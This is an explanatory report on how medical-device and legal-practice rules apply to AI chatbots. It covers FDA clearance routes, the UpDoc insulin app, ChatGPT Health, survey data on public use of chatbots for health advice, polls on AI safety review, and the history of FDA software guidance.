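# Public demand for AI services and safety review before release

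## What does it mean to approve an AI service before people can use it?

Review before release is a check that a product must pass before a firm may lawfully offer it to the public. Medicines, aircraft, pacemakers and some software go through one. Many people now take medical and legal advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems that have not been reviewed this way, mostly chatbots, which are programs that answer questions in conversational language. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules on such review for products that stayed off the market until a regulator had looked at them, but general chatbots reached the public before that happened.

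UpDoc is a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. A doctor enters the treatment plan, including the maximum dose and the blood-glucose targets. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and the app works out the insulin instructions from the plan. The company could not lawfully sell the app until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, cleared it. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it on 23 December. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the app as available only on prescription. The same patient can type the same readings into ChatGPT and ask what to do, although no regulator has cleared ChatGPT for that use. When its maker, OpenAI, launched a version for health questions called ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it announced that the product "is not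 intended for diagnosis or treatment", a statement that matters a great deal in US law.

### Gates before release and controls after it

A safety gate is any rule that keeps a product or service from the public until someone has met a condition. In product approval, the most familiar kind, a maker submits evidence about one product and an official body decides whether it may go on sale. Professional licensing applies the condition to a person. A state examines a doctor or lawyer once, then lets that person handle almost any case in the field, but can revoke the licence. Conformity assessment, common in Europe, is closer to product approval, except that the maker, or an independent body the maker pays, checks the product against published requirements and marks it as compliant.

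Other controls act only after release. Liability law lets an injured person sue, recalls remove faulty products, and consumer protection law punishes firms for misleading claims. Approval requires the maker to show that a product is safe enough before anyone uses it, whereas the later controls depend on somebody noticing a harm, tracing it to the product and having the means to complain. That works reasonably well for a kettle that catches fire but less well for advice. A patient who waits three weeks to see a doctor because a chatbot was reassuring may never connect the delay with the outcome. Approval has a similar problem, because the people who would have benefited from a product during the months of review are just as hard to count.

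### How US device law sorts a product

Whether software needs the FDA's permission depends first on whether it is a "device". The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for its outside advisers, gives the core of the statutory definition: an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended for use in diagnosing disease, or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing it. Because the definition depends on intended use, two identical thermometers can be classified differently if one firm sells its thermometer for checking fevers and another sells its thermometer for fish tanks.

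Intended use is the purpose for which a maker offers a product. The current regulation, *Meaning of intended uses* in the eCFR, defines it by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the label. The FDA can infer that intent from advertising, statements by the firm's representatives, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. It can also consider the firm's knowledge that people use the product for something the firm never advertised. But that knowledge alone does not prove a new intended use when the device already has authorisation or an exemption and health professionals are using it for the new purpose. A chatbot that has no clearance and is used by patients meets neither condition.

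Quincy Martin and Alex Peile build on this in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an opinion piece from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center. They argue that OpenAI's disclaimer does not settle the matter, because OpenAI knows that people bring it health questions and a design with no barrier against self-diagnosis is itself evidence of intent. Their argument is weakest when it moves from tolerating a use to intending it. Search engines also return pages about chest pain, and their owners know this, but nobody treats them as medical devices. Martin and Peile's best reply is that a chatbot fits its answer to the health records a user has uploaded, which older medical websites did not do. The FDA's briefing paper partly supports this reply, because the devices the agency means to oversee include software that analyses a particular patient's data and gives that patient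 a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. It is still disputed whether OpenAI offers that service or merely fails to prevent it.

If a product is a medical device, the FDA regulates it according to its risk. The agency has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*, and its *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes the requirements and route to market for each class.

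| Class | Risk | What the maker must do | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest | General controls: register with the FDA, list the device, follow good manufacturing practice, label it properly | Usually no review; some types need a 510(k) |
| II | Moderate | General controls, plus special controls for some types | 510(k), or De Novo if no comparable device is on the market |
| III | Highest: the device sustains life, is an implant, or could pose an unreasonable risk of injury | General controls, plus premarket approval | Premarket approval |

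Under the 510(k) route, a maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, called the predicate, in its intended use, its technology and, where needed, its measured performance. UpDoc's predicate was an earlier insulin-dosing system called d-Nav. The company submitted usability studies and software documentation, and the FDA's reviewers wrote "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies". Clearance can therefore mean less than a patient might suppose. The FDA found that UpDoc did the same job as d-Nav and that people could operate it safely, but it did not require a trial of whether UpDoc's users end up healthier.

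De Novo classification is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Premarket approval is the most demanding route, requiring the maker to prove directly, with clinical evidence, that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through the 510(k) route and most in radiology, cardiology and neurology. It would be hard to find a predicate for a chatbot that offered diagnoses across the whole of medicine. The FDA lists such broad diagnosis, along with care that reaches patients with little or no professional oversight, among the new intended uses that would require De Novo classification or premarket approval.

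### Software outside the gate

In December 2016 Congress took some software out of the device definition altogether, through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA Law Blog's *FDA Updates the Regulatory Definitions of Certain Software Types* (2021) lists five categories:

- software for running a health care facility;
- software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease;
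- electronic patient records;
- software that merely moves, stores or displays device data;
- certain software that helps clinicians decide, known as clinical decision support.

The clinical category has the most complicated boundary. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a function falls outside the definition of a medical device only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from instruments. It must also work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional check the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software. The same recommendation can therefore fall outside device law when a doctor receives it but inside when a patient does. Congress also let the health secretary return a function to FDA oversight,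 after notice and a comment period, if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

In addition to the statute, the FDA has its own policy, the general wellness exemption, under which low-risk products for healthy living don't go through device review. The agency loosened the exemption in January 2026.

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's decision not to enforce a rule that still applies. The FDA uses it for software that meets the definition of a device but poses little risk. One of the agency's examples is an app that lets a person enter a herb and a drug and summarizes any interactions reported in the published literature. The app may well be a device, but for now the FDA does not require its maker to seek clearance. Because the legal requirement remains, the agency can start enforcing it again without going to Congress.

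### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law also starts from the maker's stated purpose. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, medical software needs a CE mark, and for most of it the maker must first satisfy a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Software is placed in a higher class if a wrong decision based on it could do more harm. Regulators determine the "intended purpose" mainly from the label, instructions and promotional material, a narrower range of evidence than American regulators use. The regulation's preamble expressly excludes general-purpose software, even when it is used in a hospital. Great Britain still uses 2002 regulations based on older EU directives. Under those rules, makers of much medical software can place it in the lowest class and declare for themselves that it complies, though the British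 regulator has long planned to move much of it into higher classes.

### Who may give legal advice

Law has no equivalent of the FDA. Each US state licenses lawyers and prohibits the unauthorised practice of law, which means giving legal advice or drafting legal documents for others without a lawyer's licence. The rules differ by state, and Bednarz, Byram and colleagues (2026), in *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, a guide for state regulators, find no settled definition of "the practice of law" anywhere. Most states treat a breach as both a crime and a civil offence. State supreme courts hold the final authority and usually delegate the daily work to bar committees or disciplinary agencies. Those bodies seldom act, and when they do, it is often in response to a complaint from a lawyer rather than from a dissatisfied client.

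Courts and regulators try to separate legal information, which anyone may publish, from legal advice, which applies the law to one person's facts. The distinction developed around books. In *When technology & regulation clash*, Markovich (2026) recounts how the bar tried to suppress Norman Dacey's 1960s guide to avoiding probate, and how courts came to hold that general information, even in practical form, is protected speech. Markovich heads a trade association for legal technology firms and favours looser rules. Software that asks questions and fills in forms doesn't fit clearly into either category, and litigation over it has mostly ended in settlements or new exceptions.

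A ban of this kind works best against a human being, because a court can identify an unlicensed adviser and order them to stop. With a chatbot, it is unclear who is practising law. The company can reply that it publishes a general tool, and the user may be a self-represented litigant, who is entitled to conduct a court case without a lawyer. A licensing body also cannot examine a program for good character or strike it off the register.

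The ban deters the firms that are easiest to identify. A start-up selling an eviction-defence tool makes its purpose public, and Bednarz and colleagues report that founders in this field limit what their tools can do for fear of prosecution. Meanwhile, the public turns to general-purpose chatbots that no legal expert designed for the task. In their guide, Bednarz and colleagues argue for easing enforcement against the specialised tools, but concede that there is still little evidence on how consumers fare.

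### Rules for a purpose, models without one

A general-purpose model is hard to regulate under device law because nearly every step after deciding whether a product is a device depends on knowing what it is for. The FDA needs a defined intended use to determine the product's class, and it needs the class to decide what evidence to ask for. The agency acknowledges this difficulty in its 2024 briefing paper. Foundation models, the large models that other firms adapt to many tasks, generally have no medical intended use. The firm that builds a medical product from one is responsible for meeting the device rules, but it may know little about the model's training data and may not control its updates.

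Even a product with a narrow purpose can do things outside it. The FDA returns to its example of a herb-and-drug app and supposes that a generative model now writes the answers. The maker's purpose has not changed, but the app might recommend a different combination as treatment, which is a device function that nobody reviewed. Similarly, a tool for summarising a consultation might insert a diagnosis that the doctor never made.

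One way to get a language model through review is to limit what it does. In UpDoc, the model conducts the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose, as Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes. Awkwardly, a firm that narrows its product and states a medical purpose must go through review, while a firm that offers a general-purpose product and disclaims medical use may avoid it.

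In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. The law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), reports that the agency would evaluate the finished device rather than the foundation model beneath it, and would grade risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how bad a wrong output could be. The FDA did not say which generative functions count as devices. It also asked whether it might accept more uncertainty before release if there were strong postmarket monitoring, the collection of evidence on a product's safety and performance after release. None of this is policy yet, and after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took years to arrive.

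Another idea in the discussion paper borrows from medical licensing. The FDA cites two studies that, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, call generative AI too broad and changeable for the current device rules and propose competence tests instead, modeled on medical training, licensing exams and supervised practice. Such tests would suit a product with no single purpose, but the analogy may not hold. An exam is informative about a doctor partly because everyone who takes it has had years of similar training, and a model that passes the same exam may fail where no doctor would.

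### Five outcomes

When many people want an AI service that needs safety approval before release, the approval requirement can end up in one of five conditions. These differ in whether the requirement still exists, whether the regulator enforces it, and whether people get the service without approval.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | The rule stands, the regulator enforces it, and people wait for the product to pass | UpDoc reached patients after clearance |
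| Bypassed | The rule stands, but people get the same help from something that never passed | A patient asks a general chatbot about insulin |
| Narrowed | Lawmakers or regulators redraw the rule so that it covers less | The software exclusions of 2016 |
| Suspended | The rule still applies, but the regulator has decided not to enforce it | Colorado's policy on legal tools |
| Repealed | Lawmakers abolish the rule | A state ends its ban on unlicensed legal advice |

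A bypass of review happens when people use a product for a purpose no regulator has approved, while the rule requiring approval stays in force. It is easy to miss because it needs no official decision and changes neither the law nor the regulator's approval figures.

Narrowing an approval rule and suspending its enforcement can feel identical to a firm, but a rule is only suspended if the regulator could enforce it again tomorrow without changing it. Colorado suspended enforcement in September 2025, when the office that polices lawyers there became the first in the country to adopt a general policy of not prosecuting certain unlicensed legal services. Bednarz and colleagues stress that such a policy changes no law, gives a firm no defence in a civil suit and does not bind the next regulator. For hearing aids, Congress narrowed the rule itself. In 2017 it ordered the FDA to let adults buy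 some of them without a licensed professional, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. Sellers therefore have a legal right to sell those hearing aids, not just a regulator's promise, though Congress kept limits on output and rules on labelling and left buyers free to sue.

A review requirement can also hold for insulin apps while patients with the same question bypass it by using a product that has not been reviewed. ChatGPT Health is harder to classify. If Martin and Peile are right, the law already requires clearance and OpenAI is selling without it, while if OpenAI is right, the law never required any. Either way, patients are using a product that has not been cleared, so it makes sense to judge whether a product bypasses review by what people use it for, regardless of how its maker labels it.

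## How large is the demand, and is it a demand for less review?

About a fifth to a third of American adults ask AI systems about their health, and the share depends a good deal on how pollsters ask the question. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports the highest figure, from a June survey. In late winter, the health policy research group KFF asked about use over the past year (KFF, 2026), and in May it asked how often people turn to AI (KFF, 2026). Gallup and the nonprofit West Health ran a larger survey in late 2025, reported in Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* and West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* covers an earlier Pew survey.

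| Survey | Dates | Adults | What the pollster counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Fierce Healthcare | 20–26 Oct 2025 | 5,111 | Gets health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| Gallup, in West Health | 27 Oct–22 Dec 2025 | 5,660 | Used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice in the past 30 days | 25% |
| KFF | 24 Feb–2 Mar 2026 | 1,343 | Used AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year | 32% |
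| KFF | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | Uses AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever uses chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34% |

### Why the figures differ

In June, Pew first asked whether people use a chatbot at all, and about half said yes. It asked only those people the health questions, which were worded "Do you ever use" chatbots for each of eight reasons (Pew Research Center, 2026). "Ever" has no time limit, so the results include people who pasted in a blood test once. Listing eight reasons also reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget.

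Gallup's time window was much shorter. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, an Associated Press report (Swenson and Sanders, 2026), defines the 25% as use within the past 30 days, though West Health states the figure without a time limit. Gallup also asked about any "AI tool or chatbot", and 55% of its recent users had used the AI summaries in web searches, which many people wouldn't consider a chatbot.

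Even within one survey, estimates of demand depend on how often someone must use a chatbot to be counted. The 22% in Pew's October survey is the share who use chatbots for health at least sometimes. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* (2026) reports from the same survey that 7% do so often or extremely often and 59% never do, which leaves about 41% who ever do.

The best evidence of growth is KFF's May poll, because KFF had also asked about monthly use in June 2024, when the share was 17%. The share nearly doubled in two years, a rise far larger than the three-point sampling error. People still consult doctors, though. In KFF's earlier poll, 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68% had used a search engine.

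### What the companies count

The companies' figures are worldwide, so they can't be compared directly with polls of Americans. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT healthcare questions, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, does so each week. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) gives a higher weekly figure from the same month, more than 230 million, which includes wellness questions. By July, OpenAI's figure was more than 300 million, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* says the company's consumer products answer over 50 million health questions a day.

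Company logs don't rely on anyone's memory, and they can show uses that polls tend to miss. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week about healthcare for somebody else, so the answers may well reach more patients than there are users.

OpenAI's survey claims need more caution. The company reported in January that three in five US adults had used AI for their health or healthcare in the previous three months, roughly double the share Pew, KFF and Gallup found. Some of the gap may exist because OpenAI includes help with bills and insurance claims. The company also has an interest in a large number, since it uses the same report to urge the FDA to settle on a "clear and workable" policy for consumer AI devices.

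OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. If clinics open only on weekdays, about 60% of a person's waking hours fall outside those times, so the share is only somewhat higher than it would be if people asked at random waking moments.

### The reasons people give

Speed ranks first or ties for first among people's reasons for using AI in all three organisations' surveys. Among Gallup's recent users, 71% wanted answers quickly, the same share wanted additional information and 67% were curious what AI would say. Most did research before or after seeing a doctor, with 59% doing it beforehand and 56% afterwards. In KFF's poll, 65% of users called quick advice a major reason for using AI.

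Other reasons have more to do with how hard or unpleasant it is to see a doctor. In Gallup's survey, 42% wanted help outside business hours, 21% had no time to make an appointment, 16% couldn't reach a provider, 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person, and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past. Gounder, a physician, argues in *Medical freedom is a market, and it is selling you control* that patients often experience evidence-based medicine as a refusal or a six-week wait, and that a chatbot that answers at midnight without belittling them meets a real need.

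Cost, more than any other reason people give for using chatbots for health, depends on how the question is worded. In Pew's June survey, 22% of all adults, or nearly two-thirds of those who use chatbots for health, said they did so to get information "at little to no cost". Gallup found that 27% of recent users didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% were unable to pay for one. A well-insured person could truthfully agree with Pew's statement, since a chatbot is free, but would say no to Gallup's question about being unable to pay.

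### Are they shut out of care?

The surveys suggest that the health system has failed a minority of chatbot users, though advocates of easy access often describe users in general this way. Neither Pew nor KFF found that poorer adults use chatbots for health much more than richer adults. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults use them, against 33% of middle-income and 28% of lower-income adults, and that college graduates use them at nearly twice the rate of people who stopped at high school. In KFF's May poll, the figure was about three in ten in every income group. Gallup found that 84% of recent users still saw a healthcare provider.

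People's reasons for using AI for health advice differ far more by income than their rate of use does. Among recent users, 32% of those in households earning less than $24,000 a year told Gallup they had used AI because they could not pay for a medical visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. KFF found the same pattern by income and an even steeper one by age, with 38% of users under 30 giving the lack of a regular provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Insured and uninsured adults were equally likely to seek physical health advice from AI, but 30% of the uninsured had sought mental health advice from it, compared with 14% of the insured.

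Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama whom Swenson and Sanders interviewed, fits neither picture neatly. She had seen a specialist and used AI to understand the lab results. She also uses chatbots to decide whether an ailment justifies time off, because she sometimes works 70 hours a week. She has formal access to a doctor but little time to see one.

The argument that a restriction would cut off people with nowhere else to go applies to perhaps one user in six, judging by Gallup's figures for those who couldn't pay or couldn't reach a provider. (The two groups probably overlap, though not completely.) Most of the rest would still lose something convenient, and as a group they have more money and education than average.

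### Legal help

The case that people are shut out of services is stronger in law than in health, but there is much less evidence on their use of AI. Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans about chatbots and health, but far less often about chatbots and legal problems. The existing evidence is mostly about unmet need. Markovich reports that 92% of Americans with a legal problem do not get the help they need, and that three-quarters of state court cases include at least one self-represented party.

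The 92% figure closely matches a 2022 finding by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid with federal money, that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. That finding counted problems instead of people, and the figure for all Americans would presumably be lower. The court figure includes cases in which only one side lacks a lawyer, as when a bank with an attorney sues a borrower without one.

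Neither number measures how many people ask a chatbot about an eviction notice, but they do suggest what a chatbot replaces. Without ChatGPT, a person with a rash can usually still see a doctor eventually, but a tenant may have no prospect of getting a lawyer. The relevant comparison for a chatbot's legal advice is therefore often no advice at all.

### Using answers that people only half trust

Fourteen per cent of the recent users Gallup surveyed said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit they would otherwise have made. Raynes and Maese project this to about 14 million adults. That is hard to reconcile with West Health's own estimate that 66 million Americans have used AI for health, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million, which is the safer figure to use. It also includes visits that people didn't need, and 19% of users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures.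 Whether skipping visits harmed people can't be determined from a survey and would need clinical studies.

Trust among these users is low. A third trusted the accuracy of AI health information, a third distrusted it and a third did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly, and 11% had received advice they believed was unsafe. KFF found higher trust, with 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusting it "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The difference may be partly due to the scales, since Gallup offered a neutral option, which many chose, and "a fair amount" can mean only modest trust. In KFF's poll, 92% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with the physical health information they got, but only 19% were very satisfied.

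### Do users want the check removed?

Polls on AI regulation give little sign that the public wants less review. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with US technological competition. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Among Republicans, 79% chose the rules.

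When asked who should test AI before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself (people could evidently give more than one answer). Under the FDA's system, the maker runs the tests and the government judges them. None of the three options matches that, so the result is weaker evidence of public support for FDA-style review than for testing in general.

Polls from 2026 found even larger majorities. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults and found that 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% favoured letting the federal government block a risky one. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and found that they preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The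 Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a poll for another campaign group, in which 71% of Republican voters wanted mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% none.

Campaigners choose questions that suit them, but these results are consistent with Gallup's. The AI Policy Institute also offered its respondents a stricter alternative, a ban on more powerful systems, and 66% still chose standards while 21% chose the ban.

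The phrase "the most powerful systems" is a problem because it probably makes respondents think of cyberattacks or runaway machines, and few would think of asking an AI about an ear infection. Polls on AI in medicine are mostly about its use by doctors. Pew found in June that 63% of adults would like more say over whether AI is used in their healthcare, and that 72% think it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about it. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) reports that openness to AI as part of one's own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, according to Ohio State University's medical centre.

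Over the same two years, KFF's measure of monthly use rose from 17% to 29%. The two trends are compatible if people object less to AI than to someone else deciding to use it on them. A patient who uses ChatGPT has chosen to do so and can stop.

### How wording makes a majority

A poll published in July 2026 by the Goldwater Institute, a think tank that campaigns for right-to-try laws, seems to show public support for less review. Right-to-try laws let patients obtain certain unapproved treatments without the drug regulator's permission. In Goldwater Institute's *Survey* (2026), 90% of 1,000 registered voters called it important or very important that patients with terminal illnesses or rare diseases can get the most promising treatments, even before the FDA has approved them. In the same poll, 86% said it was time to update the FDA's approval process to accommodate personalised treatments.

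Gounder objects that almost nobody would call such access unimportant, and that the pollster, Fabrizio Ward, also works for President Trump. The first objection is stronger. The question describes a dying patient and a promising drug, but it doesn't mention that the drug might do nothing or make the patient worse, and it doesn't ask respondents to weigh access against any drawback. Few people would object to the word "updated", either.

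A few months earlier, KFF (2026) asked whether there is too much regulation to make sure prescription drugs are safe, not as much as there should be, or about the right amount. Only 12% said too much, while 48% wanted more, up from 39% in June 2015, and 39% thought the amount was about right. The Goldwater and KFF majorities are so large that, if both samples represent the same public, at least three-quarters of it thinks that dying patients should be able to get unapproved drugs and that drug safety rules are about right or too weak.

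A person can consistently want strict rules for ordinary medicines and an exception for people who are dying. A campaigner who quotes only the 90% presents support for an exception as support for a weaker rule. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and quote Verasight's 89% as evidence that people would accept a delay.

The questions also differ in how they present what the public loses with each further month of review. Goldwater's wording makes that loss prominent and obscures the risk. Gallup's wording mentions slower AI development, but that loss is abstract and falls on nobody in particular. A harder test would be to ask people whether chatbots should refuse all medical questions for a year while a regulator examines them. Support would surely be lower than 89%, and it might fall below half.

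### Favouring tests and using what nobody has tested

The two sets of results come partly from different people, but not entirely. Pew found that only 21% of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI use chatbots for health, against 60% of those who are more excited. But Pew counts 34% of all adults as health users, and in Gallup's 2025 survey 20% of adults did not choose to keep the safety rules. Even if all of that 20% were health users, the remaining 14 points, or about two in five health users, would be people who want the rules kept.

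Some people who use AI also worry about it. KFF found that 65% of those who had entered their own medical information into an AI tool were concerned about the privacy of that information. Worry and use are also both common among young adults as a group. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, and in Pew's June survey 44% of the same age group used chatbots for health.

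People can use an untested chatbot and still want chatbots tested before release, because a personal choice and a policy involve different comparisons. A regulator asks whether a product is safe enough to sell to everyone. A woman with a new rash late at night compares the chatbot with a search engine, waiting until Monday, and going to the emergency department. She may reasonably decide that an untested answer is better than all three and still think that somebody should have tested it. Refusing to use the chatbot would leave her with an option she considers worse that night, and it wouldn't lead to testing, since losing one user doesn't change what OpenAI or the FDA does.

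People may also rate their own judgement above other people's. KFF found that 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly are confident they can tell true from false AI health information, compared with 51% of those who use it occasionally or never. Someone who trusts herself to spot a bad answer can still want review to protect people who might miss it. Many of the questions are also mild. Gallup's users asked about nutrition and exercise as often as about symptoms, and a person can reasonably want AI advice on chest pain to be tested while asking about protein before any tests are done.

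A third of the country has used unreviewed AI for medical advice, but this doesn't show that people prefer it to a reviewed alternative. Patients have had a few cleared apps with narrow uses, such as UpDoc, but no cleared chatbot that takes any medical question, so nobody has turned one down in favour of ChatGPT. Their use of unreviewed AI does show that they won't wait for a cleared chatbot, and on that point it is better evidence than any of the polls.

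## How did chatbots come to give medical advice without device review?

The FDA tightened its policy on medical software in 2022 and loosened it in 2026, but neither version exempted chatbots that diagnose patients. General chatbots reached patients anyway because their makers declared no medical purpose and so never applied for clearance. Most of the lobbying in those years concerned software for doctors and a fitness wristband. It came almost entirely from firms and politicians, with little from patients, though by 2026 tens of millions of people were asking ChatGPT about their health every day.

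### The fight over software for doctors

Firms helped shape the exclusion for doctors' software from the start. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a trade group that dates from 2012, wanted the FDA to exempt any tool that let a doctor see how it had reached its recommendation. The FDA declined, and the coalition took its case to Congress. The coalition says those efforts led to the wording of the 2016 exclusion (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*).

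In September 2022 the FDA issued final guidance that read the exclusion narrowly. Under that guidance, a tool counted as a device if it gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease (Gonzalez and Newberger 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The FDA's main reason was automation bias, people's tendency to follow a computer's wrong suggestion or to miss a problem because no alert appeared.

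The coalition petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. It argued that the agency had gone beyond the 2016 law and was regulating the practice of medicine, which is the job of state medical boards. In the coalition's view, if a doctor can check the software's reasoning and still makes the wrong decision, the error is the doctor's. A law professor at the University of Florida filed a second petition that July, as McCarty (2023) reported in *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*.

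Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, objected in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that a tool might count as a device merely because its analysis was so thorough that doctors tended to accept it whole. He wrote that makers of electronic patient records had already left out analytical features to avoid review, and that AI would make such omissions a much greater loss. He proposed letting AI tools like these onto the market if they met FDA criteria for design and validation, then checking how they performed in use. But doctors are least likely to catch mistakes in a tool whose conclusions they accept whole, which was the FDA's original worry.

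The industry was divided over the 2022 guidance. MedTech Dive reported that Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis-detection software, and the Mayo Clinic both found it helpfully clear. But the critics had better political connections. They included the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke policies that hindered American AI. Experts soon told reporters that the 2022 guidance could be among those revoked, Healthcare Dive noted.

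All of this concerned tools for professionals. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the FDA issued the guidance, and patients could then get a single specific answer without a doctor or a clinical tool.

### What the FDA's advisers thought of therapy chatbots

In November 2024, the FDA's new Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting, on how to test generative AI devices before release, manage their risks and monitor them afterwards. Its second meeting, on 6 November 2025, dealt with chatbots that offer therapy. In its briefing paper for that meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA estimated that tens of thousands of mental health apps were on the market, most of them sold as wellness products that it had never reviewed. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital devices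 for mental health, none of which used AI.

The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the meeting by ruling broadly available AI tools out of scope, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), so the panel spent the day discussing hypothetical products. FDA staff began with a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not seeing a therapist, then described versions with less and less supervision. People with a diagnosis could buy the second version without a prescription. The third diagnosed depression by itself, and the last diagnosed and treated several conditions related to sadness in people no clinician had assessed.

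Members saw some value in the prescription version, mostly for people on waiting lists. They wanted trials that compared it with something better than a waiting list, counted how often it missed signs of danger, and began under a clinician's supervision. They would consider sale without a prescription only for mild depression. They agreed that current AI, diagnosing without supervision, could not reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts. They rated the version for several conditions the riskiest. Use by children alarmed them most. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," Bhatt said (Craven, 2025, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*).

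Apart from its claims, the version the panel rated riskiest is close to what a general chatbot already offers someone who feels low. Anyone can use it without a prescription or diagnosis, and it will discuss any condition. Panel member Jessica Jackson, of the charity Mental Health America, spoke of "playing catch up" with products built before there were guidelines.

The meeting's public hearing, with sixteen presentations, also left an unusually good record of who wanted what. The head of Kintsugi, which screens for depression by analysing voices, complained about long regulatory cycles, and the head of a small software company asked for cheaper and more predictable routes to market. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot called Ash, urged the committee to affirm that generative wellness products can be low risk under the existing rules. But the consumer group Public Citizen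 wanted rigorous trials of any AI therapy tool, and Generation Patient, which speaks for young people with chronic illnesses, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices.

Several speakers cited heavy use of chatbots as proof of need, but no speaker spoke as a user who wanted less review. The FDA also cited chatbots' popularity, though its evidence for this was a few newspaper and magazine articles.

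### The Whoop letter

Four months before that meeting, the FDA had tried to enforce its rules against a popular consumer product. In 2025, Whoop added a feature to its fitness band called Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure each day. The company met FDA officials in mid-May and wrote to them on 2 June, claiming the 2016 exclusion for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. It also told them it would keep selling the feature, according to Mondaq's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far*.

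In a warning letter on 14 July, the FDA mainly argued that a product that estimates blood pressure is a device, however its maker markets it, because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure. If that reasoning had stood, it would have applied well beyond wristbands. The FDA could presumably have used it to infer a medical purpose from a chatbot's answer about chest pain.

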